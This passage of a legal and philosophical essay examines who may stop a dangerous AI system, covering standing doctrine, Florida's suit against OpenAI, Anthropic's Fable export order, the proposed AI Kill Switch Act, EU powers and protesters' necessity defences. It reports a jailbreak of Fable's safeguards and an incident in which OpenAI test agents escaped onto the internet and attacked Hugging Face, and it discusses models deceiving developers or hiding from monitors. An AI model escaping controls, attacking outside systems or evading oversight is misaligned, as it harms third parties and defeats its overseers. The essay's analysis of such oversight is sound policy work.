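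The rule is easier to defend if an official will sue on everyone's behalf. American states have long done this. In 1907 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could stop copper smelters in Tennessee from sending sulphurous fumes over the border. The Court relied on that case in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), when it allowed Massachusetts to challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. Climate change affects everyone, but Massachusetts was losing its own coastline to the rising sea, and the Court said that states deserved special consideration when they sued to protect such interests.

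### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida used this power against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally as defendants. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. The ten counts include unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The allegations were unproven when Florida filed them, and it requested a jury trial.

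Most of the alleged victims are users, but the nuisance count also covers other people ChatGPT harms, such as those shot by a gunman. Florida does not have to find a victim willing to sue. The complaint asserts that the attorney general may bring such claims "as the public interest requires" and has wide discretion to decide when it does. It also disclaims any federal claim, which helps keep the case in state court. The *Lujan* test does not apply there because it comes from the part of the US Constitution that governs federal courts.

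Florida asks the court to bar OpenAI from misleading people about ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting the parents' consent. It also seeks damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Penalties for ten thousand violations would total up to $100 million, a small sum for a company worth over $850 billion according to the complaint.

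Florida also asks the court to find that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution" of ChatGPT in the state is itself a public nuisance, and to issue an order against whatever breaks the nuisance laws. It does not explicitly ask for a shutdown, but if the court granted both requests in full, OpenAI might have to change the product substantially or withdraw it from the state. A judge could also grant something much narrower, such as warnings and parental controls.

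The complaint mentions catastrophic risk only briefly. Its count on defective design alleges that the defendants themselves have acknowledged that ChatGPT could cause harms up to and including human extinction, and that such dangers outweigh its benefits. It then moves to what it calls more immediate harms. This makes sense for a lawyer who has to persuade a jury, because past deaths are much easier to prove than the probability of a catastrophe.

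A state also protects bystanders imperfectly. Florida's population of about 23 million would account for only 0.3 of the 100 expected deaths in the invented case. An attorney general who considered only Floridians would see little reason to sue, and one who wanted to attract data centres might see none. The farmer lives abroad and so cannot vote to replace the attorney general.

### Who can complain under the AI laws

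Among laws written specifically for AI, Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving bystanders an easier route. It lets any person complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products are safe, but according to Perez, the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

The complaint must also allege an infringement of the Act. Article 82 lets the authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. But a person who knows of such a system has no infringement to report, so the right to complain does not cover the case where an outsider's warning might be most useful.

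California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives the developer to escape its controls. The current version of the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. A developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Neither law gives the official who reads the report any power to stop the model.

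Another California law lets the attorney general and city and county lawyers sue to make a company stop using an AI system if the company has altered it so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. SB 53 does not give city attorneys this power, even when a model has deceived its developer.

Perez concludes that AI laws write "the bystander out as a source of legally valid knowledge". Anyone who sees a person caught in an escalator may press the red button, but nearly all the information the law uses to decide whether to stop an AI system comes from the company that runs it. Even a hospital or bank that notices a fault before the developer does can only suspend its own use and notify others. Perez is writing about whose knowledge counts, not who may sue, and SB 53 is a small exception because it requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public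 too. Perez does not think every complaint should be able to halt a model. Someone refused a loan wants the bank to reconsider, so rights to an explanation or a human review suit her well.

### The case for keeping most people out

One reason to keep standing narrow is to limit the number of lawsuits. A judge in another case warned that if remote risks counted, any citizen could sue NASA for not doing enough to stop meteorites. With AI, many suits would crowd the courts and also raise the chance of a wrongful stop, because a company that wins one case can still lose the next. Suppose a system is safe, and any one judge has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a stop. If 50 people sued separately before 50 judges, the chance of at least one wrongful stop would be about 64 per cent. A single suit by a state would avoid this, as would a rule that combined all the private suits into one.

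Judges may also lack the expertise. In the D.C. Circuit's skin cancer case, for example, three experienced judges misstated the risk by a factor of 145, though the case depended on it. But they reconsidered after both sides brought them better evidence, which is how courts normally learn about technical subjects. Judges also review technical decisions whenever a company contests a stop. If they can judge whether a regulator was too strict, it is hard to see why they could never judge whether it was too lenient.

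The most serious argument concerns democracy. In a 1983 essay on standing and the separation of powers, Scalia argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, which can protect itself by voting. *Lujan* likewise leaves the public interest to Congress and the president. On this view, Americans who want someone to stop a dangerous AI system should elect people who will do it, and the farmer should not be able to get a court to order a stop that he could not win through elections.

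The argument is hard to reconcile with *Lujan* itself. Congress had included a clause in the Endangered Species Act that allowed any person to sue, and the Court held that this was not enough to give the plaintiffs standing. The judges were overruling a democratic choice, although they believed the Constitution required it. The argument is also weak when the people at risk have no vote and so cannot protect themselves at the next election. In the invented case, more than 96 per cent of the expected deaths are outside the company's home country, and many of the rest are among children.

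The standing rule in *Lujan* binds only federal courts, so a state such as California could let anyone with a credible estimate of a serious danger demand a reasoned reply from the regulator within, say, 30 days. A court could then check whether the regulator had dealt with the evidence, without deciding whether to stop the system. The regulator could give one reply to everyone who raised the same danger, and people abroad could request one too.

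## What makes a government order legitimate

Even a regulator that responds to every warning about an AI system needs authority to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes several senses of the word. In the weakest sense, a government has authority if it may issue orders and enforce them, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey. In a stronger sense, its orders give people duties they did not have before. The difference matters because only the company's engineers might know how to shut the system down safely. If the regulator has only the weak kind of authority, its officials may cut the power, but the engineers do nothing wrong by refusing to help.

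### When an order should replace your own judgement

Joseph Raz's test of authority is whether you would do better by obeying someone than by judging for yourself. If you would, that person's orders replace some of your reasons rather than just adding to them. Suppose two neighbours who disagree about a fence ask a surveyor to decide. Asking her is pointless if each goes back to the old arguments whenever the ruling is unwelcome.

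Suppose the company's safety team correctly judges whether a system is too dangerous to run in 70 out of 100 disputed cases, and the regulator does so in 90. If the company always obeys the regulator, it acts wrongly in 10 cases instead of 30, but if it obeys only when it agrees, it still acts wrongly in 30 because it is following its own team's judgment.

The regulator may have this kind of authority over some decisions but not others. If it judges accident risks better than the company but knows less about repairing the fault, it has no authority on this ground to tell the engineers how to do their work. Raz also makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. A company has no similar interest in making its own decisions about risks to strangers' lives.

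In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledges that many people found his account implausible and that it relies on very few ideas. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. A private safety institute might judge AI risks better than any elected government, but most people would deny that this alone entitled it to give companies orders. Legitimacy also depends on how an institution got its power and how it uses it.

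In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) propose standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and most of them also fit a national department. An institution should not persistently violate basic human rights. It should provide benefits that people could not get from a better available alternative. It should also keep to its own procedures and goals, which they call institutional integrity. Their example of failure is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his circle.

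According to Buchanan and Keohane, the more of these standards an institution meets, the stronger its claim to rule. They do not treat the standards as strict requirements, so an institution that fails one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are grim. They also point out that outsiders cannot apply the standards to an institution that hides what it does.

These theories are too general to settle whether a particular order is legitimate, but they suggest what to look for. A legal basis shows that the official is using a power that somebody granted. Stated reasons and evidence let others check whether the government does know better. The order should be proportionate, because a narrower measure is better if it removes the danger just as well. The company should get a hearing, since it may be able to show that the danger does not exist. Somebody other than the official who gave the order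 should be able to review it. The order should also set terms for restarting the system, because the right to stop it lasts only as long as the danger.

Some of this can wait in an emergency. If the regulator in the invented case spends two days hearing the company before it acts, the delay causes about 0.55 expected deaths. Let p be the chance that the danger is imaginary and that the hearing would reveal this, which would save the 2 patients. If every death counts equally, the hearing is worth its cost when

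2p > 0.55 × (1 − p), which means p > 22 per cent.

If causing one death is as bad as failing to prevent 20, the limit falls to 1.4 per cent. A regulator could avoid most of the dilemma by stopping the system first and hearing the company the next day, provided the patients can manage without the system until then.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that phone calls from David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, and other technology leaders led to the cancellation of a planned signing ceremony. One worry was that voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement.

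Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the next day Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party.

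The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It banned access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account of the government's case. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The Spectator Australia quotes his view that Anthropic had to patch any vulnerability, "big or small". It also reports Anthropic's reply that the company was never given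 specific flaws to fix and never refused to fix anything.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given no details of the security concern in its letter and had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

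Anthropic obeyed the order while objecting to it. Buchanan and Keohane would recommend responding this way to an institution that is legitimate but flawed, since they think people should try to reform it rather than reject it. But Anthropic would have had reason to obey an illegitimate order too, because defying export controls can lead to heavy penalties.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*, and Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. For a time, some ordinary coding and debugging requests would go to an older model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports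 that Anthropic also promised the government access to models before release, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint research.

### Whether the order met the conditions

The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible and thinks it fits a model's weights best. But ordinary users send questions and get answers without ever receiving the weights.

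According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treating that exchange as a release of the technology is "a considerable stretch". The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Its rules also do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens a possible argument for the department's position, that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers (distillation). The regulation that Commerce cited also concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

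A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Such challenges are difficult because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute courts normally use to review agency decisions. A challenger must instead argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The order therefore lacked strong court review as well as a strong legal basis.

Whether the evidence was good enough depends partly on what other models could do. If an attacker who lost Fable could still find 95 of the same 100 vulnerabilities with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable would keep the attacker from finding only 5 of them. The government could answer that it feared what else the jailbreak might unlock, not the flaws it had already exposed. Engineers could test both arguments by giving the two models the same code and jailbreak attempts. The American and British governments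 had already tested Fable's safeguards before its release, so officials could have run this comparison. They also owed Anthropic an explanation of what those tests had missed.

The order was broader than the danger Sacks described. It cut off allies as well as adversaries, along with Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the flaw. The final settlement suggests a narrower measure, since it restored the model and blocked more of the risky tasks. Anthropic needed time to build the new filters, but the government could have asked it to turn off all cybersecurity help in the meantime. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies for them. R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* says that one vulnerability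 is a poor reason for a shutdown because all software has vulnerabilities that need patching.

The terms for restarting came from negotiation, not from the order itself. Fox Business noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The new filters addressed the jailbreak, but the promise of early access to later models went well beyond it. The executive order had made such access voluntary. A government that can keep a product off the market until its maker agrees to unrelated requests can get almost anything it wants, so the terms for restarting should cover only the danger that justified the stop.

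On Raz's view, the government's claim to obedience depends on its knowing better than the company. A 90-minute deadline and a letter without details gave Anthropic little reason to think that it did. The government may still have been right about the danger. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the controls may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, or may have been misguided or disproportionate.

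### Whether the motive matters

Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for "all lawful purposes", which, according to HSF Kramer, included fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Earlier in 2026 the government tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Rozenshtein calls legally dubious. The two sides were still in court in June. After the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to throw the company out. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an opinion piece in Transformer, doubts that the model seriously frightened officials and sees the order as part of the feud.

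The evidence about the government's motive is mixed. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, which is hard to explain if it feared that ability. But the warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little obvious reason to harm it. A different department gave the order and withdrew it after 18 days. Hegseth was pleased with the order, but that does not show that he caused it. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 the same month, so Anthropic was not its only target.

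If an AI system violates bystanders' claims, an official's spite in ordering it shut down does not give the company a right to keep running it. Similarly, if a restaurant has a gas leak, the owner cannot keep it open by proving that the inspector who closed it hates him, because the diners are in just as much danger either way.

But people who cannot smell the gas have less reason to believe the inspector. An official with a grudge may see a leak where there is none, and on Raz's view the owner would then do better to trust his own judgement. An order given without reasons or evidence rests almost entirely on the official's reliability, which a bad motive undermines. A bad motive would do much less to undermine an order supported by published tests.

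Motive also matters to institutional integrity. If the police fine only those speeding drivers who support the opposition, each driver deserves the fine, but the police are abusing their power. Buchanan and Keohane mention a comparable pattern in the 1990s, when the International Monetary Fund systematically relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A single order cannot establish such a pattern, and secrecy makes one harder to find. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the administration as shaping the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed the voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it.

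American courts have a practical test for decisions made with mixed motives. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had decided not to rehire a teacher partly because he had called a radio station about a school memo. The Supreme Court held that the board could still win if it showed that it would have made the same decision without the call. The same test would suit orders to stop an AI system. If the government can show that it would have stopped any company's model on the same evidence, the order can stand even if officials were also feuding with the company. If it cannot, the company should get a new decision from someone who has no quarrel with it.

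### How often anybody has the power to stop a system

Commerce had to use a power that Congress created for exports. Perez's theory helps show what a power designed for stopping AI systems would need. He asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. In June the first question was easy because Anthropic could cut off access within hours. The argument was about the other three.

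It can be difficult to identify who should receive a government order. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents found a way to communicate and escaped onto the internet. About 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, even a regulator with unlimited legal power would not have known whom to order to act.

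Perez studied how often anybody stops a harmful system, using incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only a minor part, which left 1,213.

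| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a private organisation, such as the developer | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Agencies ordered a stop in fewer than one incident in 20. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified legal authority as missing in 506 and technology as missing in 126. For autonomous systems, legal authority was the missing element in only 14 per cent of cases. New legal powers would do little to stop these systems unless engineers also built ways to use them.

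These figures are less precise than they look. The database contains only reported incidents, and stops that quietly prevent harm seldom make the news. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and reclassified five. The finding about legal authority depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although no technology can reliably screen them out beforehand.

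The study suggests that governments often have no power designed for stopping an AI system, and that an official who wants to act must then either do nothing or stretch some other law, as Commerce did. It does not show that all 972 systems should have been stopped. Some caused a minor harm that was over in seconds, like the security robot that bumped into a small child in a shopping centre in 2016 and then resumed its patrol.

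Perez surveyed forty instruments and found binding duties or powers to stop an AI system in seven. Two of these come from Korea, two from China, and one each from the European Union, California and Vietnam. Korea lets the head of any central agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many officials share the power and no institution coordinates them. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets authorities require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. None of the forty instruments fully specifies when a system may restart.

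### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would create a power for this purpose. Congressional records show that it was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its sponsor is Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Perez lists one cosponsor, the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill went to a subcommittee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

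The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from producing output and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what had happened.

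First, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. One kind is unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Others are interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control, meaning the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

This definition would probably have ruled out the June order. Fable had not killed anyone or resisted a shutdown. A user had got round its safeguards, but the system was not pursuing its own goals. The definition is less clear about OpenAI's agents in July, because they were taking part in a test but had left the test's controlled environment.

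The definition is also a problem in the invented case, where nothing has gone wrong yet. The secretary would have to wait for an accident unless the system had already deceived a monitor or pursued a goal of its own. The bill mentions measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, but only as something to consider when writing rules about what companies must be able to do. The emergency power can be used only after an incident has occurred. This limit protects companies from orders based on speculation, but it leaves bystanders exposed to a danger even when there is good evidence for it.

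A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. This procedure is much better than the one Anthropic got, but only the company could use it. A hospital patient who depended on the system would receive a notice at most. The secretary would have to report the finding to Congress, but the bill does not expressly require the secretary to give the company reasons.

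A company that disobeys an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The invented company earns $3 billion a year from its system, or about $8 million a day, so it would lose money by disobeying. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would take in more than the penalty, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to make it comply.

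The bill has no terms for restarting a model. It requires the company to preserve the model's weights and records, so a restart would be possible, but nothing obliges the secretary to lift the order once engineers repair the fault. The company would have to go back to the secretary or the court, and might face the kind of bargaining Anthropic faced in June.

### European and British powers

The EU's AI Act is already law, and it gives public authorities several powers over systems and models on the European market.

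| Power | When it applies | What the authority may require |
|---|---|---|
| Article 79, national authorities | A system poses a risk and breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most |
| Article 82, national authorities | A high-risk system obeys the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | All appropriate measures to remove the risk |
| Article 83, national authorities | Required markings or documents are still missing | Restriction, prohibition or recall |
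| Article 93, the European Commission | A general-purpose model needs restricting | Restricted availability, withdrawal or recall |

A provider that disobeys the Commission under Article 93 can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Perez, Articles 82 and 83 apply from 2 August 2026.

Article 82 lets an authority act on a risk before anybody has died, a situation the American bill doesn't cover. The EU also has better rules on giving reasons and hearing the company's response. Under its 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which Article 79 applies to these decisions, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. It can skip the wait in an emergency, and it should in the invented case, because a delay of 15 working days, or about three weeks, would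 lead to almost 6 expected deaths.

The powers are weaker when a system is already running. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority may press it or order anyone else to. An authority can act against a running system indirectly, because a recall can include disabling it. Perez also notes that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. If the company runs its system from California, withdrawing it from the European market protects European users but may do little for European bystanders, because an accident that requires only one running copy could still kill them.

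Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, proposed to regulate large data centres as essential services. It would also let a minister give regulated companies directions when a threat to their networks endangered national security, provided the directions were necessary and proportionate. This power might not let a minister switch off a dangerous AI system, because the bill was written for cyberattacks and network security failures, not for an AI system that works as its operator intends but endangers other people.

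A government power to give orders to data centre owners would still fill a gap. Perez found that no instrument in force covers the servers on which AI systems run, the chips inside them or their power supply. If a developer refused to stop a system or had lost control of it, the data centre's owner might be the only one able to stop it. But a data centre usually serves many customers, so closing the building could cut off a hospital that had never used the dangerous system. A proportionate order would require the owner to disconnect only particular machines, which is possible only if somebody knows which machines the system is running on.

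## When private persons may act

When a regulator has no power to stop a dangerous AI system, or has the power and does nothing, private people have to ask whether they may stop it themselves. In *Second Treatise on Government*, John Locke argues that where there is no government, private people may restrain and punish an offender. He reasons that people are naturally equal, so if any one person may do this, everyone may.

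Locke expected readers to find it strange that everybody has a right to punish crimes, so he asked how else a state could punish a foreigner. French law gets its authority from the French, so to a visitor from far away, its magistrates are, in Locke's phrase, "men without authority". If they may still punish him for murder, they must be using a right that everybody has. Locke's own theory of tacit consent weakens this argument, because it implies that the visitor accepted the magistrates' authority by entering the country.

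Locke held that anyone may restrain an offender, but only the injured person may demand damages or decide to forgo them. Without a government, the farmer's neighbour could stop the AI company for the farmer's sake, but he could not settle the farmer's claim for damages.

Locke also explained why people would want to give up this power. People who judge their own cause favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish too harshly. A protester who believes an AI company will kill her children is judging her own cause, and so is a company with $3 billion of revenue at stake.

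Even impartial people would cause trouble if each could act alone. Suppose 1,000 people study a safe system, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of wrongly concluding that someone must sabotage it. If their errors are independent and they all act on their conclusions, the chance of at least one attack is over 99 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

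People keep part of Locke's right after they set up a government. If a thief has already taken everything I own, I have to go to court, but if he attacks me on the road for my coat, Locke lets me kill him, because no court could give me back my life. This exception applies when a government cannot act in time, but not when it has examined the evidence and let the system run, because anyone who overrules that decision is again judging his own cause. Many AI systems fall between these cases, since no official has the power to stop them. That is a good reason to demand that an official be given this power, but a much weaker reason for private persons to exercise it themselves.

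### What the law still allows

The law lets you use reasonable force against someone who is about to injure a stranger unlawfully. Courts have disagreed about rescuers who make mistakes. In *People v. Young* (1962), a man saw two middle-aged men struggling with an 18-year-old in a New York street and went to help him. The two men were plainclothes detectives making an arrest, and one of them was hurt. New York's highest court upheld the rescuer's conviction for assault because the youth had no right to resist and the rescuer could have no greater right than he did. Most American states now protect a rescuer whose mistake was reasonable.

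Some opponents of AI describe their position in similar terms. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who urges non-violent action, as saying that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". The legal doctrine would let anyone knock away a literal gun, but it applies only to an unlawful attack that is about to happen. Running a system that no statute forbids is probably not an unlawful attack, even if it violates bystanders' moral claims.

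A person may also remove a nuisance by hand. For example, a rider may fill in a trench that injured him. He normally has to give notice unless there is an emergency, and he may do no more damage than necessary. He may also lose the right if he first asks a court to order the removal and it refuses. In the English case *Burton v. Winters* (1993), a garage belonging to a landowner's neighbours stood four and a half inches over her boundary. A judge refused to order its removal and offered her damages instead. She built a wall in front of the garage, kept defying court orders, and went to prison for contempt. The Court of Appeal held that self-help is for emergencies and for simple cases that do not justify a lawsuit, and that she could not use it to get what a court had refused her. Under that rule, someone acting on a disputed forecast about an AI system would need an emergency to justify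 self-help, because the case is not simple.

The doctrine of public necessity covers greater destruction. On Christmas Eve 1849, a fire was spreading through San Francisco, and the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop it. The owner, Surocco, had been removing his goods and sued for those he could have saved. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court held that Geary owed him nothing. It traced the right to destroy property in a fire to natural rights "independent of society or civil government", so a private neighbour could have exercised it too. But the court also required the necessity to be clear, and in this case nobody disputed that there was a fire.

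Someone who damages property to save his own usually has to pay. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted properly but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Surocco also lost property for other people's benefit, and many lawyers think the city should have compensated him. A person who wrecked a server hall to save a city might therefore owe its owner nothing, while someone who did it to save his own business would have to pay for all the damage. Neither case permits killing a person, such as a night guard.

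A company needs far less justification to protect its own computers than to interfere with someone else's property. In the July 2026 intrusion that Perez recounts, OpenAI's agents were already attacking Hugging Face, and Hugging Face defended only its own property, so it did not need to know whose agents they were.

### Why a future danger seldom qualifies

Protesters who break the law usually rely on the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes a ruling of 30 April 2026 about activists who had entered poultry farms. California allows the defence only in an emergency that threatens physical harm and leaves no lawful alternative. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers well in advance, which made it hard to believe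 they were responding to an emergency. They also had not used a procedure for reporting cruelty to the authorities.

Several legal theorists criticize the emergency requirement. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her in a week, and her only chance to overpower him is today. It would be absurd to make her wait until he raises the knife. These theorists conclude that people should be allowed to act at the last chance to prevent a harm, however far off the harm is. An AI accident might happen without warning, so the last chance to prevent it could come on a day when nothing seemed wrong.

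But the prisoner knows what will happen if she waits, and she cannot call the police. In the invented case, the chance of an accident on any given day is about 1 in 3.65 million, so a saboteur could claim on any day that it might be the last chance to act. Unlike the prisoner, he could take the estimate to a regulator, a newspaper or a legislator. These alternatives may well fail, but courts generally do not treat a lawful alternative as unavailable just because it has not worked, since otherwise anyone who lost an election could claim necessity.

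Someone who relies on a careful estimate can more easily meet the reasonable belief requirement. But he must also reasonably believe that his own act will prevent the harm, and sabotage is unlikely to last. Suppose he halts the system for three days before the company restores it from a copy. That prevents about 0.8 expected deaths, but it also causes 0.2 if the danger to the hospital patients is spread over the 30 days their hospitals need to find a replacement. He therefore saves only 4 lives for each death he causes, compared with 50 for a regulator who keeps the system off until engineers repair it.

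Federal courts on the west coast are stricter than California's state courts. After protesters splashed fake blood around a tax office in Tucson in 1989 to oppose American aid to El Salvador, the Ninth Circuit ruled that necessity never excuses people who break a law other than the one they are protesting against. One of its reasons was that such protesters can always lobby Congress. Under this rule, someone who blocked an AI company's doors to protest against its work could not use the defence, because she would be breaking trespass law to oppose something else.

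### The trial of a Stop AI protester

Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development, has tried to use the necessity defence. Two members planned to rely on it at a trial scheduled for January 2025, but the first member to stand trial in San Francisco was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher. On 22 February 2025, she and others sat in front of OpenAI's headquarters doors, which the group had chained and padlocked. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

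Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity and subpoenaed Sam Altman, but a judge quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. The jury convicted her on all four charges in 2026. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one of them, interference with a business, on free speech grounds. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail and had to serve seven.

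The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), reports that Kaufmyn hardly disputed what she had done and that the jury was not persuaded her fear justified it. Juries do not give reasons, so this one may have accepted all of Russell's testimony and still thought she could have moved to the pavement. Locking a front door also does not switch off an AI model. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* quotes her belief in "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", which is a long time for a court that requires an emergency.

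The verdict is not unusual. KTVU's *San Francisco 'Golden Gate 26' protesters guilty on misdemeanors* describes the trial of seven people over a protest against the war in Gaza. Their lawyers said the protesters felt they had no choice. The jury convicted them of misdemeanours and could not agree on a felony charge. In Britain, a protester on trial cited the people who pulled down houses during the Great Fire of London. The judge replied, according to The Canary, that those people had been saving others from immediate danger.

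The poultry farm ruling may give later protesters a narrower defence. Some crimes, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, require a particular intention, and an honest mistake about the law can show that the defendant did not have it. The activist had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful, and the court held that the jury should have been able to consider them. Simpson notes that the defence does not apply to simply refusing to leave. Even when it succeeds, it does not establish that the defendant had a right to act as he did.

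### Breaking the law to persuade people

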